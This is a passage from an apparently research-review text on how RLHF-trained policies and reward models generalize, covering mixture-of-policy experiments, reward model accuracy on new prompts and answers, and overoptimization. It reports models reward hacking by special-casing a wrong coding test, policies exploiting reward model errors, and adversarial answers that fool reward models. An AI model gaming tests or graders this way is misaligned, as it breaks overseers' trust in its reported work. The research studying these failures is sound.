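Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyzes a related instability, in which several actions tie for best and a tiny change in the reward switches the optimal policy from one to another. Xu proves that a bonus for randomness makes the switch gradual, though it somewhat lowers the reward the policy achieves. The KL penalty has a similar effect. Suppose the reference model gives two tied answers equal probability, and the reward for one then rises by 0.01. Without a penalty, the optimal policy would always give that answer. With β = 0.05, it would give it 55% of the time. The penalty therefore steadies behavior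 on prompts that receive a reward. Xu's theorems concern changes in the reward and don't directly cover prompts outside training.

### Alice and Bob

Games leave open whether language models fail in the same way. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* takes up this question with models whose internal alternatives the researchers know because they put them there. The paper first puts its mixture heuristic into mathematical form. For N policies with weights w₁ to w_N that add up to 1, the probability of answer y to prompt x is

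π_w(y|x) = w₁ · π₁(y|x) + … + w_N · π_N(y|x)

Now hold the policies fixed and let training adjust only their weights. Write each weight as w_i = exp(η_i) / Σ exp(η_j), so that raising η_i raises the weight of policy i. Let r_i be the average reward that policy i earns on the training prompts, and R̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. Following the gradient of R̄, which is the direction of steepest improvement, changes each η at the rate

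dη_i/dt = w_i · ( r_i − R̄ )

A policy gains weight when it earns more than the mixture's average and loses weight when it earns less. Suppose two policies each have a weight of 0.5, and one earns 0.6 on the training prompts while the other earns 0. The average is 0.3, so their η values change at rates of +0.15 and −0.15. The paper proves that if this continues, the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one on the training prompts shrinks to zero. Rewards on other prompts don't appear in the equation.

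The second part of the proof covers ties. If two policies share the top training reward, the one that began with more weight pulls further ahead. A policy that fails on new prompts can therefore beat one that succeeds on them, only because it started with more weight. The result is exact only for this simplified model, since real training can also change the policies themselves.

To see whether a real language model would behave this way, the researchers taught Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, two policies named Alice and Bob. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school-level science questions. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. Each gives its name first, which shows which policy is active. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,500 examples made from 375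 questions, the model answered as each policy about half the time.

They then applied reinforcement learning to 480 questions labeled A, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Over five runs, accuracy on questions labeled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, about the original model's score before any of this training. Accuracy on questions labeled B fell from 0.40 to 0. The model now almost always answered as Alice. Training on the B questions instead made the model answer as Bob, and accuracy on the A questions fell to 0.

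The two sets contain identical questions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the result. A model that answers a question correctly under one label refuses it under the other. The reward is also correct for both sets, because the same answer key applies to each. No one ran the checker on the B questions, but it would have given every refusal zero.

If the model was Alice half the time before reinforcement learning, accuracy should have roughly doubled, but the reported numbers don't match this. The researchers traced the discrepancy to measuring accuracy at temperature 0, which magnifies small imbalances between Alice and Bob. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

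They repeated the experiment with other models and with other ways of distinguishing the two policies. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Version | Questions used in reinforcement learning | The other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (main experiment) | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38% → 79% | 39% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% → 65% | 35% → 0% |
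| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, with a wrong letter in place of a refusal | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Gemma 3 4B, reading questions against science questions, no labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, with reasoning in English or Chinese in place of names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

The last two rows are the most realistic because the questions had no labels, so the model could tell the two kinds apart only by their content and format. The collapse still happened. In the language version, one policy reasoned in English and answered only A questions, while the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only B questions. Reinforcement learning on B questions rewarded only the final answer, yet the share of A questions on which the model reasoned in Chinese rose from 40% to 95%, and most of its correct answers on A questions disappeared. A KL penalty with β = 0.04 didn't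 prevent this failure.

### More policies, and a tie between two of them

A larger version used six labels and 20 policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer. Reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F led the model to follow the one policy that answered exactly those three. Accuracy reached about 60% on them and fell to 0 on B, C and E. The researchers had in mind a model that is unsure which kinds of task its developers train on. Training could make the model better at telling those tasks from others, and make it behave worse on the others.

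Another version replaced the letters with years. Each of three policies answered questions up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Examples of these policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning data, respectively. After reinforcement learning on questions labeled 2025, the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time. After a second round on questions labeled 2026, it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Accuracy on questions labeled 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

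The first of these rounds is a direct case of underdetermination, because the 2025 and 2026 policies both answer questions labeled 2025 and earned equal rewards. The 2025 policy won, although the 2026 policy was more useful because it would also have handled the following year. The 2025 policy had started with three times as many examples, and the mathematical result above predicts that such a lead will grow.

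The zero on 2027 questions is less informative because none of the three policies answered questions from that year, so reinforcement learning had no successful policy to select. The same is true of Alice and Bob, since neither answered both sets. The researchers acknowledge that they built the failure in. They call their models existence proofs and don't expect them to look much like natural failures. They also found it hard to remove the labels, the spoken names and the simple questions all at once. The experiments show that reinforcement learning with correct rewards can bring out such a failure, raising it from about half the answers to all of them. They don't show how often ordinary pretraining leaves a model with separate policies like these.

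### Correct labels on every training answer

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) started with an ordinary chat model, GPT-4o-mini, with no refusals planted in it. They gave it coding problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass that test only by cheating, with a special case written for that one input, which is an example of reward hacking. The prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28% of its answers.

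The researchers sampled 10 answers per problem using a prompt that encouraged cheating. They kept only the honest answers and checked them with a second language model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the encouragement removed from the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated more than the original. When they left the encouragement in the training prompt, cheating fell.

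The researchers think the honest answers still contained reasoning that leaned toward cheating. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, and in 32% the model stated an intention to pass them. Trained without the encouraging prompt, the model learned to reason this way on its own. Training on the finished code without the reasoning would help check this explanation. A commenter suggested doing so, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable but hadn't tried it.

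The effect also depends on the starting model. The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. In every model, training without the encouraging prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

This result is narrower than the title may suggest. The method filters answers and then trains the model to imitate them, which is supervised fine-tuning with no reward model or KL penalty. In RLHF, the policy would keep writing new answers during training, and an accurate reward model would give any new cheating a low score. Here the set of 146 answers was fixed, so training could not penalize new cheating in this way. The labels were also perfect only for the final code, since nobody graded the reasoning.

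The experiment also doesn't involve unfamiliar inputs. Training and test problems came from the same source, which is why the researchers distinguish their finding from goal misgeneralization. But as in the coin and flight examples, the label didn't fully determine the behavior. Many lines of reasoning lead to the same honest program, and a label on the program can't distinguish between them. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

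### How strong is this evidence?

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak. The review drew on published work, a database of examples and interviews with six researchers who work on the risk, none of them skeptics. Hadshar called the known examples "sparse, open to interpretation, and not in themselves harmful". She couldn't tell whether the evidence was thin because the problem won't affect AI systems much, or because it will appear only once systems pursue goals more consistently than they did then.

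The later Alice and Bob experiments answer part of this and leave much less room for interpretation than the games do. The model's output states its policy, and the use of identical questions rules out inability as an explanation for the failure. The experiments also extend the result to language models of up to 27 billion parameters. They weaken one of Hadshar's two readings by showing that a mixture of simple habits can produce the failure without a persistent goal.

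Little has changed on her other points. The newer cases are also artificial and harmless. The most natural example here is still the agent that followed the anti-expert, which predates her review. Shah and colleagues offered only one possible case from a deployed language model, InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting, and they were unsure whether it counted.

None of these experiments shows how often this failure occurs in practice. Results such as "accuracy fell to 0" come from situations designed to make the failure possible, and the number of such designs that work does not indicate how often developers run into the failure by accident. Shah and colleagues make the same point about their own examples. They suggest estimating the rate by listing the features that happen to stay fixed during a system's training, varying each one at test time, and counting how many cause the system to pursue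 the wrong thing.

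## How accurate do reward models remain on unfamiliar prompts and answers?

Unlike the fixed rule in the coin game, a reward model learns its judgments from examples, so it can misjudge unfamiliar input. When it does, its rejection of an answer shows little about the policy. Experiments across languages suggest that a reward model can stay useful when the prompts change, but the evidence on new answers is less encouraging. In one study, a reward model with steady accuracy on standard test pairs disagreed with people on more than a third of the pairs written by policies.

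### What an accuracy figure means

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. Even a perfect reward model wouldn't reach 100%, because people disagree about which answer is better. OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers.

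A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each person picks the better answer with probability q, and people make mistakes independently. Two people then agree with probability

A = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2, which is 0.84 when A is 0.726 and 0.75 when A is 0.63. A reward model that always picked the better answer would therefore match one person's choice on only 84% of pairs in the first case and 75% in the second.

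Accuracy also depends on how different the two answers are. Wang and colleagues trained 10 reward models on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, changing the order of the training data each time. For each validation pair, they averaged how strongly the models favored the answer the human chose, and asked GPT-4 to label the same pairs.

GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models scored the chosen answer furthest above the rejected one. It agreed on 54.4% of the pairs where the models scored the two answers almost equally, and on 16.4% of the 500 pairs where they scored the rejected answer furthest above the chosen one. A reward model's accuracy can therefore fall on a new test set just because the set contains more close or mislabeled pairs.

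A reward model's confidence can also fail to match its accuracy. Its confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring answer is the preferred one. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* compares confidence with accuracy using the expected calibration error, the average gap between the two across groups of pairs with similar confidence. If a reward model is 90% confident on 100 pairs and right on 70 of them, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. A reward model that is poorly calibrated on new prompts could score the rejected answer far above the preferred one.

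### New prompts

*Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) tests whether a reward model trained in one language can guide a policy in another. The experiments, on summarization and open-ended dialogue, used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection. Human judges compared the resulting answers with those of the SFT model in the new language. Reward models transferred consistently, and one trained in a different language sometimes gave better results than one trained in the policy's language.

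The best-of-N results are the more direct evidence about the reward model because best-of-N doesn't change the policy's weights. If the reward model chose at random, its picks would be no better than a random sample and would win about half the time. A win rate above 50% shows that its choices are better than chance on average, but not how often it ranks individual pairs correctly. Translation also changes the prompts and answers together, while the kind of task stays the same.

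This transfer suggests that a reward model could accurately reject bad answers in Spanish even if the policy had received RLHF only in English. But the policies in these experiments were trained on the target language, so the study doesn't show how a policy with English-only RLHF would behave in another language.

Transfer can also fail, as the developers of Nemotron-Cascade found, so success across languages is weak evidence about a shift in subject or difficulty.

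In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested a much smaller shift. They divided questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, into sets for SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning. The reward model distinguished good answers from worse ones about equally well on all three sets. Because the questions had a common source, this is weak evidence about unfamiliar prompts in general. But it makes new prompts an unlikely explanation for the errors the researchers found next, when they replaced the dataset's answers with answers from their own policies.

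### New answers from the policy

Lu and colleagues had two SFT policies of different quality answer the same 1,000 questions from the reinforcement learning set. Annotators with expertise in computer science chose the better answer in each pair without knowing which policy had written it, and they could use search engines. The best reward model then scored the same pairs. It disagreed with the annotators on 35% of them according to the paper's abstract, but on about 40% according to the body.

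An appendix supports the higher figure, giving an agreement rate of 60.5% (39.5% disagreement) for models built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Agreement was about the same for larger models, at 60.7% with 13 billion parameters and 60.4% with 70 billion.

These numbers may not show a collapse in the reward model's accuracy, because the same appendix probably has two column headings swapped. It lists 66.1 for the 7-billion-parameter policy's performance and 5.24 for the reward model's, but the paper rates policies on a 10-point scale and reward models by percentage accuracy. If the headings are swapped, the reward model was right on only 66.1% of the standard pairs, and its accuracy fell by less than 6 points on the policies' answers.

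Human disagreement may account for some of the rest. If a reward model picks the better answer with probability a, it matches one annotator's choice with probability

a · q + (1 − a) · (1 − q)

Lu and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed with one another. If they agreed as often as OpenAI's labelers, the 60.5% match rate would mean that the reward model picked the better answer about 66% of the time. At Anthropic's lower agreement rate, it would be about 71%. Even a perfect reward model would have disagreed with the annotators on 16% of pairs at OpenAI's rate, or 25% at Anthropic's, so human noise alone can't explain the actual disagreement of about 40%.

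The policies in this test had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the reward model and the annotators disagreed before any policy could learn the reward model's weaknesses. The disagreement also seems to have affected the results of RLHF. When the researchers removed the questions on which the two disagreed, RLHF produced a better policy, and the improvement was statistically significant.

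To find such questions without human labels, they developed a score called SEAM. For each question it adds up

P(y|x) · max( r(x, y) − r(x, y*), 0 )

over a set of bad answers y, where y* is a good answer and P(y|x) is the SFT policy's probability of writing y, adjusted for length. An error therefore counts for more if the policy is likely to trigger it. Removing the 20% of questions with the worst scores improved RLHF performance by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference.

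Bad answers that GPT-4 wrote on purpose gave the best results. Answers that an attack algorithm had edited to fool the reward model gave the weakest, because the policy would almost never write them. It assigned their tokens an average probability below 1 in 9,000. So a reward model can have serious flaws that rarely affect a particular policy. It can also do poorly on a policy's ordinary answers, even when no one is trying to fool it.

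### Answers that training selects

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it favors answers that the reward model overrates. Asking people to check the answers at every step would be slow and expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large "gold" reward model to simulate them. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller "proxy" reward model trains on those labels, and the policy trains on the proxy's scores. Researchers can then score the policy's answers with both models throughout training.

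Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the typical pattern of overoptimization, in which the proxy's score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. This can happen early. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that the policy in their simulation with a gold model performed best after about 50 training steps.

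Collecting more comparisons of the SFT model's answers may not make a reward model accurate on the current policy's answers. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly will make some errors however it is trained. Training on these comparisons finds the parameters that best fit the SFT model's answers, which are generally not the ones that best fit the current policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues prove that with such a reward model, standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

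In one toy problem, an action is a point in a two-dimensional square, and a very small network has to learn a bumpy reward function. The network accurately ranked pairs of actions from the initial policy. As the policy moved away from that starting point, the network's accuracy dropped quickly, and the true reward rose at first, then began to fall.

Developers can look for the same divergence without a gold model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained separate "train" and "test" preference models (their name for reward models) and used only the "train" model to train the policy. The two models' scores for the policy's answers agreed early in training and then diverged.

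This kind of divergence is good evidence that the policy has begun to exploit errors specific to the "train" model. Agreement between reward models is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because two models can share mistakes, as Eisenstein and colleagues found.

Overoptimization also affects how to interpret a reward model's decision to score the policy's answer below another answer. Each score can be treated as the answer's true quality plus an error. Because RLHF makes high-scoring answers more likely, the errors on the policy's answers tend to be positive. If the policy's answer still scores below a single answer from the pre-RLHF model, the rejection is more likely to be accurate, because the bias favored the rejected answer. If the comparison answer is instead the highest-scoring of 16, its error also tends to be positive, which biases the comparison the other way. None of these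 studies tests how far either bias carries over to unfamiliar prompts.

Reward accuracy doesn't always decline during reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge model whose reward is its estimated probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated the judge on answers from four other models, froze it, and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps. In each run, they checked 25,600 of the policy's answers against an answer key withheld from the judge.

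The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout training. The policy's answers grew longer, but this did not raise their rewards. A constant shortfall cancels out when we compare two answers to the same question, so the judge's rankings matter more here than the shortfall. The judge ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than a conventional judge did at every level of difficulty.

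A test of accurate rejection needs this kind of measurement. But this one covers a short training run on questions with definite answers, so the result may not hold for advice or summaries, which have no answer key.

### Keeping a reward model accurate as the policy changes

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the current policy's answers and then retrain the reward model on their choices. Because this takes time and money, researchers have looked for methods that need no new human labels.

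Ackermann and colleagues reuse the original comparisons but change how much each one counts. A pair receives the weight

w = [ π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x) ] / [ π_ref(y⁺|x) · π_ref(y⁻|x) ]

where π is the current policy and π_ref is the SFT model that wrote the answers. If the current policy is twice as likely as the SFT model to write each answer, the pair counts four times as much. The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. In a summarization experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%.

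It is unclear how much of this gain came from a more accurate reward model. The weights can vary enormously, so the researchers compressed them by capping each ratio at 10 and raising it to the power 0.001. The highest possible weight was then about 1.002, and a pair that had become a million times less likely would have a weight of about 0.986, so the weighting barely distinguished one comparison from another.

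In a separate test with a single training run per method, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Changing only the reference for the KL penalty, while keeping the original reward model, gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement. The paper reports reward model accuracy on the policy's own answers only for the toy problem, not for the language models.

Bukharin and colleagues search for a reward model's mistakes before an ordinary policy can exploit them. They train an adversarial policy to maximize

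r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y)

where r₁ is the reward model under attack, r₂ is a second reward model, and λ is typically greater than 1. The answer must also score above the SFT model's average on r₁. The adversarial policy therefore learns to write answers that one reward model likes and the other strongly dislikes.

The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human annotators confirmed a mistaken ranking in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they checked. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. Another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and the third rewarded answers without punctuation.

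The researchers added about 1,000 adversarial answers to the training data as rejected examples, with ordinary SFT answers as the preferred ones. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with standard RLHF. The process took three times as much computing.

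The method can't find errors that both reward models share. Disagreement between reward models is also a poor substitute for a judge. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 on the adversarial answers but only −0.05 on ordinary SFT answers, so disagreement would be almost no help in identifying which rejections of ordinary answers were correct.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that common forms of adversarial training often fail against attacks they weren't designed for. Combining several forms gave broader protection and reduced reward hacking in RLHF.

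Another approach is to feed the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes as it processes text. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. During reinforcement learning, they keep updating the part of the reward model that reads these states, along with its final scoring layer. For each prompt, they use the policy's highest-scoring answer as the preferred example and its lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one.

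On test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI preferences, the original reward model was right 72.3% of the time. Adding the hidden states without training lowered accuracy to 68.3% with one policy and 69.2% with another. Training then raised it to 77.4% and 78.6%, respectively. The hidden states seem to help, since replacing them with random noise produced a worse policy than ordinary reinforcement learning.

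But the updates use the reward model's rankings as labels. If it ranks a bad answer first, the next update reinforces the mistake. UltraFeedback also supplied the prompts for reinforcement learning, so the accuracy gain isn't evidence about unfamiliar prompts. A reward model that takes the policy's hidden states as input is also a less independent check on that policy, because a misleading internal representation could affect both.

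| Method | Effect on the policy | Evidence about the reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting old comparisons (Ackermann and colleagues) | Summary win rate rose from 62.9% to 73.6% | Accuracy on the policy's own samples, in a toy problem only |
| Adversarial training (Bukharin and colleagues) | Stayed above its starting point for 2–3 times as many steps | Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, rose from 83.3% to 84.0% |
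| Reading the policy's hidden states (Huang and colleagues) | Win rate of Llama 3 8B on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark rose from 30.2% to 38.2% | Accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6% |

All three methods produced better policies, which suggests better training signals. None of the studies reports how often the improved reward model correctly ranks a language model's current answers. The policies were also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

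### When is a reward model "still accurate"?

A benchmark score may reveal little about how useful a reward model is in training. Adversarial training raised the RewardBench score in the table by only 0.7 points, yet the new reward model supported useful training for at least twice as long. A developer who looked only at the scores would have had little reason to prefer either model. Harder benchmarks may separate reward models better. reWordBench (2025), for example, makes hand-designed changes to the text of existing test pairs, but the changed pairs still don't contain answers from the policy under test.

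The difference greatly affects how many of the reward model's rejections are accurate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the policy's answer is worse than the comparison answer on 30% of unfamiliar prompts, and that the reward model is equally accurate whichever answer is better. If it is right 83% of the time, it correctly rejects the policy's answer on 24.9% of these prompts and wrongly rejects it on 11.9%, so about 68% of its rejections are accurate.

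In the StackExchange study, the reward model agreed with people on only 60.5% of policy answers. At that accuracy, it would correctly reject 18.2% of the policy's answers and wrongly reject 27.7%, so only about 40% of its rejections would be correct. A researcher who relied on the benchmark figure would blame the policy for most of the rejections, even though most were the reward model's mistakes.

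High benchmark accuracy is evidence only that a reward model can rank answers like those in the benchmark. The model may still be inaccurate on a given policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts. Low benchmark accuracy is a good reason to distrust the model's rejections.

About 400 independently judged pairs, each with one of those answers and its comparison answer, would be enough to estimate how often the reward model agrees with the judge to within 5 percentage points. The sample should include pairs from late in training, because accuracy measured on an earlier version of the policy may no longer apply.

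## What happened when summarization and instruction-following models were tested on new inputs?

Two older studies tested how a reward model and a policy trained on its scores each handled a shift from Reddit posts to news articles. On news, the best reward model in each study agreed with people at least about as often as people agreed with one another. In the later study, the RLHF policy's summaries did worse against human-written ones on news than on Reddit. But a model trained only to imitate examples declined about as much, so RLHF probably didn't cause the decline. Neither study counted how often the reward model rejected the policy's summaries.

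Both studies used models that are now old. The 2020 study used GPT-3-style models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and the later one used LLaMA 7B, an open model Meta released in 2023. There seems to be no published repeat of either test on models from 2025 or 2026.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained models on 123,169 Reddit posts that included short summaries by the people who posted them. Training had the same three stages as InstructGPT's. The models learned to imitate the posters' summaries, and the reward models learned from 64,832 human comparisons between summaries. Each policy was the same size as its reward model, either 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters.

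For Reddit posts, labelers preferred the smaller RLHF policy's summary to the post author's 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. They preferred the larger RLHF policy's summaries about 65% of the time, even after a correction for their greater length.

The researchers then gave these models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training. Labelers rated each summary from 1 to 7 instead of comparing summaries directly, because models trained on news wrote about twice as many tokens. The RLHF policies scored well above the SFT models trained on Reddit, and the larger one almost matched a model of the same size trained on news summaries. The main text graphs these ratings but doesn't give exact values.

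RLHF had an advantage in this comparison because it used thousands of hours of labelers' work that the SFT models did not. Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries. Some of RLHF's better transfer to news may therefore come from the extra human data rather than the training method.

The reward models were also trained only on Reddit comparisons. On news summaries, the larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time and the smaller one 62.4%. Labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

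Under the simple model of human error used earlier for the InstructGPT labelers, the larger reward model was about as reliable on news as one labeler, but it still misjudged roughly one pair in five. The labelers' 66.9% agreement with each other implies that each picks the better summary about 79% of the time, so a perfect reward model would have agreed with them on 79% of pairs. The larger reward model's 66.5% agreement with labelers corresponds to picking the better summary about 78% of the time, and the smaller one's 62.4% corresponds to about 71%.

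In another test, the larger reward model scored original summaries higher than versions with people's roles swapped 97.2% of the time. But it favored longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This bias could distort a count of how often the reward model rejects the policy's summaries of news articles. Those summaries were about half as long as the ones from models trained on news, so the reward model might score a good short summary below a worse long one.

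The reward models were less accurate when both summaries in a pair came from RLHF policies, agreeing with labelers 62% of the time. Two summaries from the same kind of policy tend to be similar, so these pairs may just be harder to judge. The researchers also found overoptimization when they trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model with different KL penalties. As the policies moved further from the SFT model, labelers at first liked their summaries more, then less. Eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

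### The same shift with LLaMA 7B

Kirk and colleagues used the same Reddit data to compare three ways of producing summaries with LLaMA 7B: SFT, RLHF starting from the SFT model, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. They chose training settings using only the Reddit data, because a real developer wouldn't have examples of the unfamiliar prompts. GPT-4 then compared each system's summaries with human-written references.

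Best-of-16 won most often on both Reddit and news, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three won less often on news. The generalization gap, which is the win rate on Reddit minus the win rate on news, was similar for all three.

The paper shows these results as bar charts and gives exact win rates only for a small check comparing GPT-4's judgments with people's. For each dataset, two people and GPT-4 judged summaries of 25 posts or articles against the references.

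| Summaries from | Judge | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | GPT-4 | 40% | 24% |
| RLHF | People | 48% | 30% |
| SFT | GPT-4 | 40% | 8% |
| SFT | People | 40% | 30% |

The SFT model lost 32 points on news and the RLHF policy lost 16 when GPT-4 judged the summaries, compared with 10 and 18 when people did. With only 25 inputs, a single win rate can be off by almost 20 points in either direction, so the table doesn't show which policy held up better. But if GPT-4 generally underrates the SFT model's news summaries, the SFT model's true gap is smaller than the bar charts suggest, and the RLHF policy would have lost more on news than the SFT model did.

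The reference summaries are another source of doubt. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, so these references were not especially good. They were also written for a different purpose than the Reddit summaries, which the researchers had limited to 24 to 48 tokens. A policy that kept to that length could lose to a news reference because its summary left things out, even if it summarized as skillfully as before.

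### Did the reward model or the sampled model cause the loss?

Kirk and colleagues infer that the reward model did not cause the drop in performance on news, because SFT and best-of-16 dropped equally. Best-of-16 uses the SFT model to write 16 summaries and the reward model to pick one. If both models had become worse on news, best-of-16 should have dropped more than the SFT model alone.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the SFT model wins 40% of the time on Reddit and 20% on news, while best-of-16 wins 60% and 40%. Both win rates are 20 points lower on news, and the reward model's selection adds 20 points on both datasets. If the reward model had chosen at random on news, best-of-16 would have won only 20% there, a drop of 40 points.

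Equal differences in win rate can reflect different gains in quality, but this doesn't weaken the argument. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raising a win rate from 40% to 60% requires a quality gain of 0.81, while raising it from 20% to 40% requires a gain of 0.98. Equal gaps in win rate in this example would therefore mean that selection helped slightly more on news.

A less obvious weakness is that the benefit of selection also depends on how much the 16 summaries differ. If quality and scores both follow bell curves, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 raises quality by about

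1.77 · ρ · σ

where ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality among summaries of the same text, and σ is the standard deviation of their quality. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1 the gain is 0.89. With ρ = 0.4 and σ = 1.25 it is also 0.89. If the SFT model's summaries varied more in quality on news, a less accurate reward model could have produced the same benefit. The paper doesn't report how much their quality varied.

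Direct measurements of accuracy make this less likely. Kirk and colleagues tested their reward model and GPT-4 on human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released.

| Agreement with a labeler's choice | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | about 70% | about 66% |
| Reward model | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4 | 71.7% | 65.5% |

The reward model's accuracy fell by 4.2 points from Reddit to news. Kirk and colleagues note that labelers also agreed less on news, which lowers the highest accuracy any model could reach. They think the reward model may not have become worse. Under the simple model of human error, the reward model picked the better summary about 91% of the time on Reddit and 88% on news, a loss of about 3 points.

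This was mainly a test of new prompts. The summaries in the released comparisons did not come from the LLaMA policies, so the 71.6% figure is weak evidence of how well the reward model judged those policies' own news summaries. The earlier drop to 62% on pairs written by RLHF policies is a reason to expect a lower figure for those summaries.

On both datasets, GPT-4 agreed with labelers less often than the reward model did. The reward model had an advantage because it had trained on choices made by similar labelers. Even so, when GPT-4 and the reward model disagreed about these summaries, the labeler was more likely to agree with the reward model, so GPT-4 is a weak judge of which rejections are accurate.

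### What the comparison with best-of-16 says about RLHF

Best-of-16 and the RLHF policy started from the same SFT model and used the same reward model. But best-of-16 applied the reward model directly to the news summaries, while the RLHF policy had learned from the reward model's scores only on Reddit. If the reward model's judgments had failed to carry over into the policy's behavior on news, the RLHF policy's performance should have dropped more than best-of-16's.

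Their gaps were fairly similar, which is evidence against a large failure of this kind. RLHF trailed best-of-16 on news, so the SFT model could produce better summaries than the policy usually wrote. But RLHF also trailed on Reddit, which suggests that its shortfall comes more from incomplete training or the KL penalty than from the change of prompts.

This evidence is based on averages, so the policy could have acted against the reward model on some kinds of article and done better than expected on others without changing the overall gap.

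### Instruction following

For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used LLaMA 7B models released with AlpacaFarm, a framework that simulates human feedback. They tested these models on familiar instructions from the same source and on two unfamiliar sets, AlpacaEval and the harder Sequential Instructions. Sequential Instructions contained requests with several related steps, such as sorting a list of emotions into two categories and explaining why each belongs there. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI language model, wrote these requests. A model won a comparison when GPT-4 judged its answer better than a reference answer, which text-davinci-003 had also written.

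RLHF did better than best-of-16 on all three sets, and best-of-16 did better than SFT. On AlpacaEval, the three systems had similar generalization gaps. On Sequential Instructions, RLHF generalized much better than SFT. The paper again shows the rates only in a bar chart.

GPT-4 also compared the systems' answers directly. The win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against SFT were each about 3.5% higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions. This difference did not appear when each system was compared with a fixed reference, so Kirk and colleagues recommend using several measures.

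The paper offers possible reasons for RLHF's advantage but doesn't test them. One is that RLHF trains the policy on answers it wrote itself, including unusual ones, while SFT trains it only on example answers. Another is that SFT can push a model to state things that conflict with what it learned in pretraining.

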